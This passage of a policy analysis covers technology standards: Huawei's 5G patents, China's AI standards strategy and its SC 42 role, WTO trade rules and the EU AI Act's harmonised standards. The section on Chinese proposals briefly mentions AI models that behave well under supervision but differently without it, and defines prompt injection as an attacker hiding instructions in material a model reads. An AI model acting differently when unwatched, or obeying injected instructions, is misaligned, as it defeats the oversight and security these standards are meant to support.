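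Huawei's success in 3GPP could not prevent any of this. Having its technology in the standard gave it no claim on TSMC's factories or Google's software. Governments may even have found it easier to exclude Huawei because 5G is an open standard. Ericsson, Nokia and Samsung build equipment to the same specifications, so an operator can replace Huawei's base stations and its customers' phones will still connect. Replacing them is expensive and takes years, but the operator doesn't have to give up 5G.

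Huawei's patents kept their value. In 2021, while its total revenue was falling sharply, its licensing income exceeded its licensing payments for the first time. This may be partly because Huawei was selling fewer phones and so owed less to other patent owners, but it also earned new money from abroad. About a third of its licensing income in 2024, or some $210 million, came from the United States, according to The Mobile Network's *Advancing Innovation with Openness*, and its recent licensees include Qualcomm and HP. American companies paid for these licenses while the US government was keeping advanced chips from Huawei.

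The US government also did not try to remove Huawei from the standards committees. In June 2020 the Commerce Department changed its rules so that American companies could share technology with Huawei for standards work without a licence. Some had held back from meetings that Huawei attended, and the government feared they would lose influence. Both governments evidently valued seats on the committees, but neither could use them to undo the other's trade policy.

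Huawei's phone business has since recovered in China. TechNode's *Huawei grows as China's smartphone shipments fall 15.4% in third quarter* (2026) reports that its shipments rose in a shrinking market. To recover, Huawei had to find new ways to design and make its own chips, which was too costly for its licensing income of $800 million a year to have paid for. Yicai Global's *Huawei's First-Half Profit Falls 36% Amid Record R&D Spending* (2026) attributes much of the fall in profit to research spending and the price of components.

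### Do standards make leaders?

Sanctions on one company show that leading in a standard is not enough to keep a lead in the market. They don't show whether standards strengthen companies or whether companies that are already strong have more to offer a committee.

The order of events suggests that research comes before leadership in standards. Huawei began to study 5G in 2009, seven years before 3GPP chose its channel codes, and its sales in China helped to pay for the work. It has spent more than a fifth of its revenue on research and development in each of the past five years. Qualcomm bought part of its position in 2006, when it paid roughly $600 million for Flarion, a specialist in the radio technique later used in 4G and 5G. *Mapping the International 5G Standards Landscape* (2021), from the American think tank ITIF, concludes that governments should support laboratories and technical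 training first, because that is where the ideas for standards come from.

Still, committee work can earn a company more patents on a standard than its research alone would. In *An empirical study on the determinants of essential patent claims in compatibility standards* (2011), Bekkers, Bongard and Nuvolari compared patents that owners had declared essential to W-CDMA, the main 3G technology, with a control group of other patents. Technically valuable inventions were more likely to be declared essential, but the owner's involvement in the standards process mattered more. In *Just-in-time patents and the development of standards* (2015), Kang and Bekkers found that companies filed patents shortly before 3GPP meetings and then sent the inventors to argue for them. These patents had less technical merit than others.

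In *Patents and the Performance of Voluntary Standard-Setting Organizations* (2008), Rysman and Simcoe came closest to separating two possible effects, that standards bodies pick important inventions and that they make inventions more important. They compared patents that companies had disclosed to four standards bodies with similar patents that had not been disclosed to them. Later patents cited the disclosed ones far more often and over a longer period, as one would expect if committees pick good inventions. But citations also increased after disclosure, which suggests that the standard itself made the inventions more important. Rysman and Simcoe treated this second result cautiously, because a company may disclose a patent just when it expects the technology to take off.

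These three studies measure citations and patent claims, not whether a place in a standard helps a company sell more equipment or makes its country richer. To test that, a researcher would need to compare companies with equally good proposals that won or lost almost at random, not because of market power.

### Where leadership did pay

Qualcomm gives the best support for the claim. In the last quarter of 2025, its licensing unit had revenue of $1.59 billion and kept 77 percent as profit before tax, according to Qualcomm (2026). Its chip business, with nearly seven times the revenue, kept 31 percent. Royalties like these can pay for the research behind the next standard, which then brings in new royalties, but very few companies benefit from this cycle on Qualcomm's scale. LexisNexis conservatively estimates the whole market for cellular royalties at about $15 billion a year, while smartphone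 makers took in $114 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

Patents also help companies that earn little from them directly. A manufacturer with a large portfolio of essential patents can trade licences instead of paying for all the ones it needs. Huawei's rates are "subject to reciprocity". The saving doesn't appear in its licensing income, so the $800 million understates what the portfolio is worth to it. A third benefit is time, because engineers who help to write a feature understand it early and can start designing chips before the text is final. Rivals can read the published contributions too, so the head start is probably a matter of months.

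Leadership in standards brought larger gains when regions used different ones. In the 1990s Europe required its operators to use GSM, a rule that ITIF says was meant to favour European manufacturers, while American operators built networks on Qualcomm's CDMA technology. A government that mandated its own standard could keep out companies that built for another. National standards could also backfire, as in Japan, where phones designed for Japanese networks sold poorly elsewhere. With 5G, the industry settled on essentially one standard, which gave patent owners a world market for their licences but removed much of the protection that separate standards had given manufacturers at home.

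### Who profited from 4G

The companies that gained most from 4G were generally not the ones that had written the standard. Advocates of standards leadership often cite 4G because American companies were strong in the technology and the United States became the centre of the app economy. Fast mobile data made ride-hailing and mobile video practical for ordinary users. Apple and Google controlled the app stores and took a commission on many sales, and Facebook sold advertising on phones. Uber needed 4G networks, but it could build on them for the price of a data plan without owning any of the patents, and so could a competitor in any other country.

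Europe had similar advantages in standards. Ericsson and Nokia were among the main contributors to the 4G standard, and the operator TeliaSonera opened the first commercial 4G networks in Stockholm and Oslo in December 2009. Sweden produced Spotify, but most of the large platforms came from the United States and from China, where barriers limited foreign competition. American companies had a large home market, plenty of venture capital and control of the two main phone operating systems. These advantages explain the difference between the United States and Europe better than their shares of the work in 3GPP do.

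Nokia was once the world's largest phone maker, and it kept a leading role in mobile standards even as Apple and Android took its customers. In 2014 it sold its phone business to Microsoft but kept its patents. In 2024 it earned about €1.9 billion from licensing, roughly a tenth of its revenue, partly from companies that had replaced it in the phone market. Nokia still profits from each of their phones, but Apple and Google decide which apps those phones may run and what the apps may do with users' data.

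## China's standards strategy and its record in AI

Huawei reached the top of the 5G rankings as a single company, funding its research largely from its own sales. The Chinese government has a standards policy for the whole economy, and AI is one of its priorities.

### From China Standards 2035 to the 2021 Outline

China Standards 2035, the source of much of the alarm in Washington, was a research project that the Standardization Administration of China (SAC) began in 2018 to study how the country should organise its standards work. The argument inside China was largely about who should write Chinese standards. The state had long written most of them itself, but reforms that started in 2014 let industry associations publish their own. According to Sheehan, Blumenthal and Nelson's *Three Takeaways From China's New Standards Strategy* (2021), the project continued in that direction, and ministries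 and local standards offices fought its recommendations because they stood to lose power.

The project led to the National Standardization Development Outline, which the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued in October 2021. The Outline set four main numerical targets for 2025:

- an average of less than 18 months to produce a national standard
- results that can feed into standards from at least half of state research projects on key shared and applied technologies
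- more than 50 "standards innovation bases", where companies and researchers develop standards together
- 85 percent alignment between Chinese and international standards

Only the last of these concerns other countries' standards. The Outline also commits China to take an active part in ISO, the IEC and the ITU, to align standards more closely with Belt and Road countries, and to hold more talks with the BRICS group and Asia-Pacific economies. It sets no quota for Chinese-led international standards.

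China can meet the 85 percent target by rewriting its own standards to match international ones or by getting Chinese standards accepted as international ones. Foreign governments worry about the second method, but the first is much easier. China's general guidelines on risk management, for example, are identical to ISO 31000. Sheehan and colleagues would put little weight on the figure because officials have wide discretion over what counts as alignment.

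*A New “Great Game?”* (2022) is a study ordered by the US Congress and written by CIRA, a research centre at the American defence contractor Exovera. It found that official Chinese documents measure success mainly by counts, such as posts held and international standards led, and that the government pays its highest awards for contributions to international standards. Many people therefore had a reason to raise any official total of Chinese-led standards.

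In 2024 the industry ministry set separate targets for AI: at least 50 new national and sector standards by 2026, and Chinese participation in at least 20 international ones. Domestic work has gone much faster than the target required. SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025) counts 344 standards in China's AI programme by December 2025, 64 more than in July. Companies and research institutes do most of the drafting, while the state chooses the priorities, supports the committees and approves the standards. *China's Approach to AI Standardisation* (Zhu, 2024) calls this arrangement "enterprise-led and state-guided".

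### WAPI, TD-SCDMA and New IP

China had tried to promote its own standards long before the Outline. In 2003 the government announced that all Wi-Fi equipment sold in China would have to use WAPI, a Chinese security protocol for wireless networks. The encryption algorithm was secret, so foreign manufacturers could get it only by working with a small group of Chinese companies, some of them competitors. Sheehan and colleagues say that in the 1990s and early 2000s China wrote standards that differed from international ones to keep foreign products out, and WAPI fits that description well. The US government objected, and in April 2004 China suspended the rule. It then took WAPI to ISO and the IEC, whose members voted it down in 2006 and approved an American-backed rival. Chinese regulators later pressed phone makers to support WAPI, but the same phones also supported ordinary Wi-Fi security,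 which most people used.

TD-SCDMA, a Chinese technology for 3G, got much further. The state-owned company Datang developed it with Siemens, and in 2000 the ITU accepted it as one of several 3G standards. China did not license 3G networks until January 2009, when 3G was already well established elsewhere. The government assigned TD-SCDMA to China Mobile, the country's largest operator, and let two smaller operators use the foreign technologies. China Mobile signed up many customers but offered a poor selection of phones, and Apple did not sell an iPhone for its network until January 2014. Almost no operator outside China built a TD-SCDMA network.

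Chinese companies did gain useful experience from TD-SCDMA, which sends and receives on the same frequencies at different times. They used that experience in a version of 4G that operators in India and Japan also adopted. But that version was part of a common world standard, and foreign companies helped write it.

In September 2019 Huawei and its Chinese partners proposed New IP at the ITU, as a replacement for the basic protocols that carry data across the internet. Huawei argued that the existing protocols could not meet the needs of future uses such as holographic calls. Western governments and internet engineers feared that the new design would help states control traffic. The IETF, which maintains the existing protocols, replied that it saw no need to replace them. The ITU never approved New IP, although parts of the idea came back under other names. China had unusual influence in the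 ITU at the time. Houlin Zhao, a Chinese official, was its secretary-general, and according to Clingendael, a Dutch research institute, Chinese companies submitted 830 technical specifications for wired communications in 2019, more than Japan, the United States and South Korea combined.

TD-SCDMA was widely used only where the Chinese government could tell an operator to build it. WAPI shows that the government's power is limited even in its home market when a standard would cut local users off from equipment that everyone else has.

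### The 78 international standards

On 24 November 2026 China's State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) announced that China had led the development of 78 international standards on AI. According to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026), 29 of them are foundational, covering areas such as data governance, human-computer interaction and trustworthiness. The other 49 are for particular sectors, and 15 Chinese technical bodies worked on them.

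SAMR's total of China-led standards includes both published standards and projects that have barely begun. People's Daily Overseas Edition's *中国牵头的AI标准，海外用起来了吗？* ("Are China-led AI standards in use abroad?", 2026) describes several of the sector standards. The IEC has published the first part of a series on predictive maintenance, which uses AI to judge when industrial equipment needs repair. A standard on AI in the running of smart cities, with experts from 16 countries, and a guide to smart warehouses have only been approved as projects.

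SC 42 is the best place to check what the foundational standards cover. In December 2025, SESEC listed 11 Chinese-led SC 42 standards, six of which had been published.

| Subject | Published | In development |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and control | Controllability of automated AI systems | Risks in generative AI |
| Data and documentation | Data quality process | Model descriptions |
| Measuring performance | Tests of classification | Tests of classification and three other tasks |
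| Computing and model design | Computing devices; computational approaches; knowledge engineering | Training efficiency; adding knowledge to trained models |

Only two of the 11 are mainly about safety. The published one, ISO/IEC TS 8200, covers how a person or another system can observe an AI system's state and take control of it when necessary. This is an important safety problem, but the document is a technical specification, which ISO and the IEC use when a subject is not ready for a full international standard. The performance standards could also help safety work, since a developer has to measure errors before reducing them. Most of the rest would help companies build AI systems or describe them consistently.

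SC 42 had published 40 standards by September 2025 and had 61 more projects under way, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025). China had thus led about 15 percent of the published standards and was leading about 8 percent of the active projects. These shares are respectable for one country among 49 voting members but far from dominant.

The other foundational standards on SAMR's list must come from other committees or from projects that began in 2026. One group concerns affective computing, in which a machine detects a person's emotions and responds to them. Fan Kefeng, a vice president of the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), told People's Daily Overseas Edition that these standards would make robots, cars and customer-service systems safer and more trustworthy. The EU's AI Act bans most systems that infer people's emotions at work or in schools.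 A Chinese-led standard could become the accepted way to build such a system without changing that ban.

### Posts in SC 42

China has had a strong interest in SC 42 from the start. The committee held its first meeting in Beijing in April 2018, three months after CESI published a white paper on AI standards. DigiChina's *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table* (2018) explains that Chinese officials wanted a "right to speak" on AI because they felt others had written the rules of the internet without them. They also hoped to make Chinese companies more competitive and to lead on safety and ethics.

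SAMR now reports 155 registrations of Chinese experts in SC 42, which may include the same person more than once. SC 42 had more than 800 individual experts in September 2025, so the Chinese share is below a fifth.

Chinese experts also lead two of the five numbered working groups, on data and on computational approaches. SC 42 still listed an American as convenor of the data group in September 2025, and SESEC reported a Chinese convenor that December. SAMR presents the two posts as 40 percent of the total, but this leaves out six active joint working groups that SC 42 runs with other committees. If the remaining posts have not changed since September 2025, China has two of 15 convenors, or 13 percent, and Ireland has three.

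The subjects of the groups matter more here than the totals. Irish convenors lead the group on trustworthiness, which does much of the safety work, and the foundational group, whose work includes the management-system standard ISO/IEC 42001. British convenors lead the joint group on testing. Chinese members can send proposals and experts to all of these groups but do not lead any of them.

The national affiliation of SC 42's leadership is less clear. ANSI holds the secretariat, and its nominee, Wael Diab, has been chair since 2017. ANSI's *Movers and Shakers* (2026) lists Diab's employer as Futurewei Technologies, Huawei's US research subsidiary. The post would therefore count as American by country but as Huawei's by corporate owner. Because the chair has no vote, this example shows the weakness of such counts more than it shows who controls SC 42.

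### Proposals on generative AI and inference security

The Chinese project most directly relevant to AI safety is a guide to the risks of generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. SAC proposed it in April 2024 in *Information technology — Artificial Intelligence — Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024), with An Qing of Alibaba as project leader. SAMR calls it the first proposal for an international standard on the governance of generative AI.

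An outline from June 2024 lists eight objectives for developers and users to consider. Some would be familiar to Western safety researchers, such as keeping humans in control and preventing catastrophic harm. Under the first, the outline mentions models that behave well under supervision but differently without it. The second includes preventing help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The other objectives cover manipulation, accuracy, privacy and copyright, transparency, fairness, and security. For each objective, the guide is meant to help an organisation judge how likely and how serious a failure would be, and decide who should deal with the risk at each stage of a system's life.

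One line of the outline, under accuracy, would probably have met resistance. It says that generated content needs to agree with "mainstream social values". The phrase is vague, but in China the government has a large say in what it means. Zhu reports that a Chinese national standard on generative AI lists violations of "core socialist values" first among its security risks. The outline's phrase is vaguer than that, and other countries have had two years to remove it.

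Even if the phrase survives, the document will offer guidance, not set a pass mark. A company could follow it by considering each risk, recording its reasons and releasing the same model as before. The project is also running late. SAC planned a committee draft for August 2025, but ISO/IEC records show the project entered that stage on 8 May 2026. ISO still lists it there, with further comments and votes to come.

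China is unlikely to adopt the guide as it stands. At the December 2025 meeting that SESEC attended, experts from Alibaba Cloud presented a Chinese national standard on the same subject. They had also contributed to the international guide and had borrowed its structure, but they said that its technical provisions probably would not suit China. They expected the national standard to differ too much to count even as a modified version of the international one. Many Chinese experts wanted to publish the national standard before the international guide was finished. A CESI expert was more optimistic, telling People's Daily Overseas Edition that Chinese developers could apply the international guide directly in product development, content review and testing. Developers may end up using both documents, but they will have a stronger reason to follow the one that Chinese regulators use.

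The second proposal concerns inference, the stage at which a trained model answers users' requests. It groups threats by whether they affect the inputs, the service that runs the model, the outputs, or the underlying hardware. They include prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, and leaks of one customer's data to another. Developers everywhere face these problems, and most would welcome a good common method, so the standard, if adopted, could greatly improve security while giving China little power over anyone.

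### Use outside China

SAMR's count shows what China has led, but that work affects practice only if a committee publishes the text, a country or company adopts it, and engineers follow it. The strongest example of a Chinese-led AI standard that has got beyond publication is ISO/IEC 5259-4, on data quality for machine learning. Fan told People's Daily Overseas Edition that European bodies had adopted it and that it had become an important technical reference for assessing compliance with EU rules on AI.

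The first part of this is true. CEN approved the text without modification on 18 May 2025, according to the European edition, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). JTC 21, the European committee for AI standards, had taken it over from ISO and the IEC. National standards bodies in 34 countries then had until November to adopt it.

There is much less evidence for the second part. The Estonian catalogue entry for the same ISO/IEC text lists "None" under the EU directives or regulations it supports. Without a reference in the EU's Official Journal, following the standard gives a company no presumption of conformity with the AI Act, though auditors may still use it as a source of good practice. Europe also adopted the other main parts of the series at the same time, including some that China had not led, so this was probably a routine decision to keep the series together.

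The standard's content also limits its power. It describes how an organisation should plan what data it needs, evaluate and improve the data, and check the result, with separate guidance on matters such as labelling. It does not define particular services, platforms or tools. A European developer that follows it may get better data, but will not become dependent on a Chinese supplier or have to accept a Chinese view of what a model may say.

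China is also promoting its national standards directly. SAMR and the industry ministry plan to translate 78 of them into 12 languages. These are separate from the 78 international standards and cover subjects including AI agents, smart devices and machine vision. SAMR has already published foreign-language versions of a first group of 15, some in Khmer and Lao. Translation makes the standards available to foreign engineers, but it isn't evidence that they use them.

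China is more likely to have influence in Laos and Cambodia. Their ministries joined Chinese organisations in a declaration on AI standards, the Nanning Initiative, and China has begun joint standards projects with both countries. A small country with few AI specialists may find it sensible to adopt a complete set of Chinese rules, especially if it also buys Chinese equipment. If Laos required AI systems in its hospitals to pass a Chinese test, for instance, foreign suppliers would have to comply. But the test would be binding because of Lao law, and China would have gained this influence without a vote in SC 42.

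A similar worry arose over facial recognition. In December 2019 the *Financial Times* reported that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among the companies proposing ITU standards for facial recognition and video surveillance. Developing countries often base policy on ITU standards, and critics feared that surveillance companies would write standards that suited their own products and did little to protect privacy. The concern was reasonable, but Chinese companies were already selling surveillance systems in dozens of countries, so buyers evidently had not been waiting for ITU standards. A standard could still help those companies if cities copied it into their purchasing rules. Tenders that cite the ITU standards would be much better evidence of this than a list of who wrote the drafts.

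Chinese companies still face many difficulties with certification and trade abroad because laws and standards differ, according to Sun Wei, the SAMR official who presented the figures. A meeting of Huawei, Alibaba and other companies in April 2026 had reached much the same conclusion, according to SESEC's *SAC/SC42 (Artificial Intelligence) April Updates* (2026). These difficulties suggest that the 78 international standards have not given China control over foreign markets.

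International committees also influence China's standards. A Chinese national standard on AI risk management, published in October 2025, draws on an ISO/IEC guide that Europe has also adopted. The Chinese standard grades organisations on how well they plan for, assess and treat risks. It is voluntary, but CESI has announced trial assessments in the software, internet, finance and defence industries. SESEC warns European companies that Chinese customers may soon ask for such an assessment, because voluntary standards in China have often become conditions for doing business. If that happens, China would be using its market to enforce a method taken partly from an international committee.

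### Three readings of the record

Wong and Fedasiuk are alarmed by China's standards strategy. They describe standards as one part of a diplomatic campaign that also includes a Chinese plan for global AI governance in 2023, a programme of help for developing countries in 2024 and an action plan in 2025. They expect the spread of Chinese rules to help Chinese exporters and raise costs for American ones. They accept that China's engagement may be more performance than substance, but think it would still win China goodwill. Their strongest evidence is the political content of Chinese domestic rules, and the reference to "mainstream social values" in the generative AI outline gives them some support. But they have no example of an international AI standard in force that contains such a rule.

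The sceptics rely more on how committees and the Chinese bureaucracy work. Wilson, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, pointed out that committees reject weak proposals however many a country sends. Sheehan and colleagues, at Carnegie, argue that much of the Chinese strategy needs no response, and that strict standards for young technologies could trap Chinese companies in methods that soon become outdated. There are signs of this problem in AI. SESEC reports that a draft standard on programming different makes of AI chip met overwhelming criticism at a workshop in April 2026 because many major Chinese chip producers could not meet its requirements. But Sheehan and colleagues also wrote in 2021 that new subsidies could encourage collusion and that the wave of activity would have large and uncertain effects abroad. China's AI standards work has grown since then, as predicted, but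 that growth is not yet evidence of more control.

Clingendael takes a position in between. It argues that China does not want to replace the international system and is reshaping it gradually from within. By September 2019 China had signed 90 agreements on standards with 52 countries and regions. Clingendael expects partners that adopt Chinese standards to support them later in international bodies, and European practitioners told its researchers that countries do sometimes align their votes, which the rules forbid. It also points to China's 90 ISO committee secretariats in March 2025. (Its text ranks China second after Germany, but its own table gives the United States 92.)

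This is the most plausible of the three accounts, because it describes how bilateral deals could produce votes. Its last step is weak, since Clingendael gives no example of an AI standard that passed because China's partners voted for it. The voting rules also make that difficult. If all 49 voting members of SC 42, and nobody else, voted for or against an enquiry draft, China would need 36 allies to pass it but only 12 to block it. Agreements with developing countries could therefore help China block a safety requirement it disliked well before they gave it enough votes to impose its own.

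## How a voluntary standard becomes a legal requirement

Even if China won enough votes to pass a standard in SC 42, developers could ignore it. A standard gains legal force when, for example, a legislature writes it into law or a trade agreement obliges governments to follow it. Governments can also regulate AI without an international standard, as China and the United States have done.

### The WTO rule

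The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade aims to stop governments from using product rules to keep out foreign goods. When a relevant international standard exists or is nearly finished, Article 2.4 requires governments to use it "as a basis" for their technical regulations, which are mandatory rules on what a product is like or how it is made. If a regulation follows the international standard and serves an accepted aim, such as safety, the agreement presumes that it is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade, and a country that objects has to prove otherwise.

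In the leading case, Peru challenged an EU law that reserved the name "sardines" on tinned fish for one species found mainly in European waters. An international food standard let sellers use the name for other species too, including one that Peru exported, with a qualification such as "Pacific sardines". In 2002 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the EU, which changed its law the following year. The Appellate Body also decided that a standard can count as an international standard even if the countries that wrote it did not reach consensus. A government that loses a vote in ISO could therefore have its own laws challenged for departing from the standard it opposed.

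But the exceptions are broad. A government may depart from an international standard that would be "ineffective or inappropriate" for a legitimate aim, and the agreement's listed aims include national security, health and safety, and preventing deception. Article 2.4 gives climate, geography and technological problems as examples of why a standard might not be suitable. In the sardines case, Peru had to show that the standard would have met the EU's aims. A country that used ISO/IEC 42001 to challenge a strict AI law would struggle to show this, because a management-system standard guarantees no particular level of safety.

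The agreement also applies only to goods, not services. An AI system built into a car or a medical scanner crosses the border as part of a good. The EU notified its draft AI Act to the WTO's committee on technical barriers in 2021, so it evidently expected the agreement to apply to at least part of the law. A chatbot that runs on a server abroad looks much more like a service, and a model that customers download is hard to classify. The WTO's separate agreement on services requires only that members take account of international standards when they judge whether certain national rules comply with it.

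Enforcement is also uncertain. Only governments can bring a case, and the Appellate Body stopped hearing new appeals in December 2019 after the United States had blocked the appointment of judges. The rule therefore leaves most of the power with national regulators. People who write an international standard gain a legal argument that their governments can use. That argument is likely to help them more with AI in machines than with the most advanced AI models, which companies mainly offer online.

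### From a Commission request to a presumption of conformity

EU law gives standards a more direct role. The AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, which include software that screens job applicants and AI used as a safety component in some regulated products. It states most of them in general terms. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" without giving a figure. Since 1985, the EU has often written product laws this way and left the technical detail to standards bodies.

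The process starts with a formal request. The Commission sent CEN and CENELEC its first request for AI standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, and replaced it with an amended one, M/613, in June 2025. Experts from the national standards bodies draft the standards in JTC 21, a committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission said that seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers. They explain the law to the experts, but they cannot vote and do not write the text.

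*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) explains that each draft needs an annex linking its clauses to the articles of the law they support. The draft then goes to the national bodies for a public enquiry, in which anyone may comment, and normally for a formal vote. Since 2023, EU law has reserved the main decisions on such standards for the national bodies. A company can send experts to propose wording, but unlike in 3GPP, it has no vote of its own on the result.

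The Commission then checks whether the finished standard fulfils the request and protects people as well as the Act demands. Its checklist requires reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. In February 2025, about a dozen officials tried the checklist on all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together.

Following a standard creates a presumption of conformity only after the Commission approves the standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that sells recruitment software can then show that it followed the relevant clauses instead of defending its own method of meeting each requirement, and a regulator who disagrees has to explain why this was not enough. Providers of some biometric systems may also assess their own systems if they apply harmonised standards, but must otherwise use an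 outside body. Companies can still choose another method, but the extra cost and legal uncertainty give them good reasons not to.

### Why the EU did not rely on ISO/IEC 42001

An international standard can enter this process if JTC 21 adopts it. The Vienna Agreement allows CEN and ISO to develop a text together and vote on it in parallel, and CENELEC has a similar arrangement with the IEC. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists several ISO/IEC projects among the supporting standards for M/613, including one on AI system logs and one on evaluating systems that process language.

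Another project on their list is the second edition of ISO/IEC 4213, on measuring performance in classification and three other tasks. It appears to be one of the Chinese-led projects in SC 42. If so, Chinese experts are leading work on a method that European companies may use to show how accurate their systems are. That gives them real influence, but not the power to decide what error rate is acceptable. JTC 21 also has direct contact with Chinese experts, though this has not given China a vote. Its chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, spoke at a standards forum in Shanghai in July 2026, where discussions with Chinese standards organisations covered testing and possible cooperation, according to CEN-CENELEC (2026).

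Adoption by JTC 21 doesn't guarantee citation. Europe adopted ISO/IEC 5259-4, the Chinese-led standard on data quality, without giving it legal effect under the Act. ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard published in December 2023, had a better chance because Article 17 requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. But the Commission's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the standard did not fully match the Act, according to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*.

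The Commission told the Ombudsman that ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act had different overall objectives and understood risk differently. In ISO's management standards, risk is the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, and the effect may be good or bad. In the AI Act, risk is the probability of harm combined with its severity. A recruitment company could regard biased rejections as a small risk to its business even if they seriously harmed the applicants. Under ISO/IEC 42001, organisations are expected to assess the effects of their systems on individuals and society, but the standard leaves them largely free to decide which effects are acceptable.

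JTC 21 therefore wrote a new standard for Article 17, EN 18286:2026 (prEN 18286 in draft). CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission cited it on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first standard published to support the Act.

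The members of SC 42 had achieved what advocates of standards leadership recommend by getting the world's first AI management standard published, and companies were already using it. But they could not make the EU accept it as proof of compliance, because the Commission had kept that decision for itself.

### The missing standards

EN 18286 is one of seven main standards that JTC 21 is preparing for high-risk systems.

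| Standard | Subject | Articles of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | 17 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | 12–14 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | 15 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias management | 10 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | 10 |

The other six were still in development in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service keeps up to date. They include those that deal most directly with how a system behaves. A provider can thus get a presumption of conformity for how it organises its work, but not yet for its system's accuracy or a person's ability to oversee it.

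To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided that six of the most delayed drafts could skip the formal vote and go straight to publication if the national bodies approved them at the enquiry stage. This removes a last chance for national bodies to reject a text that has changed since the enquiry. Nannini and colleagues give the end of 2026 as the target for finishing the work.

None of these standards is for general-purpose models, the AI Act's term for models that can do a wide range of tasks, such as OpenAI's GPT series. By October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for these models. It points their developers to a code of practice published in July 2025, which they can use to show that they meet their duties under the Act, but which gives no presumption of conformity. The developers of the most capable models therefore have less to gain from JTC 21's work than a company that sells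 recruitment software, and a seat on the committee currently gives little control over how developers test those models.

### Who writes the European drafts

*Bias baked in* (2025), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 members of JTC 21. Of these, 55 percent worked for companies or consultancies and only 9 percent came from civil society. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) also describes an imbalance. Large companies can pay staff to attend meetings for years, but start-ups and small charities often cannot.

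The Commission gave the Ombudsman a different account, citing a 2025 survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. Both findings could be correct, because the survey's "independents" may include consultants, whom Corporate Europe Observatory counts as industry, and an expert who works alone may still have large technology companies as clients. The Commission has no official figures that would settle the matter.

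Some groups outside industry have important roles. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group on risk and quality management. The European Trade Union Confederation leads a group on inclusiveness, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. The EU gives these three organisations and an environmental coalition a total of about €4.2 million a year, but this has to cover all their standards work, not just AI.

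The Commission argues that companies have to take part because they understand the technology and will use the standards. It also rejected a proposal to apply the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. That requirement would prevent AI providers from helping to write the standards, which is a fair objection to copying the rule in full but doesn't explain why experts should not have to declare who pays them.

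Outsiders cannot easily find out who JTC 21's members are or who employs them. In January 2025 the European Commission (2025) told Corporate Europe Observatory that data protection and copyright prevented general publication of the committee's membership list and minutes, and that interested people could apply to join through their national standards body. Even the internal list does not give members' employers, and under a code of conduct participants must not reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent.

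Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who opened an inquiry in September 2025. The complaint relied partly on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in free access to them. The Commission replied on 12 February 2026 (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). It argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, and that the judgments therefore do not apply to drafts, minutes or experts' contributions.

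The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not satisfied, and on 27 November 2026 she asked the Commission to be more transparent about the development of the AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to comply, but the Commission often finds it embarrassing to refuse publicly.

The membership figures alone do not show that industry has weakened the standards. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt warn in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that industry's part in writing standards could weaken the limits on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human supervision. To test this, a researcher would need to compare early drafts with later ones and see who requested each change. JTC 21's confidentiality rules make that almost impossible, which is the best argument for the Ombudsman's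 request.

### How late standards delayed the law

CEN and CENELEC missed the April 2025 deadline for delivering the standards, then missed the August deadline set by the amended request. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, so companies faced legal duties without the standards meant to explain how to meet them.

The European Parliament and Council responded with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed the rules for systems in areas such as recruitment and education by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. The preamble lists late standards as one reason, along with a shortage of other guidance and delays in setting up national authorities.

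The delay has a lasting effect because it lets more high-risk systems onto the market under an exemption for older systems. A provider that lawfully sells one unit of a system before the new date can generally keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects to the Omnibus for a different reason. She thinks the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time" instead of fixing it.

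The official explanation includes no accusation that any member delayed the work on purpose. Still, the episode shows that drafters can affect a law without winning a vote on its content. If legislators won't apply a law until the standards are ready, anyone who can prolong a technical dispute can help postpone the law. A company that dislikes the requirements may gain more from another year of discussion than from a slightly weaker clause.

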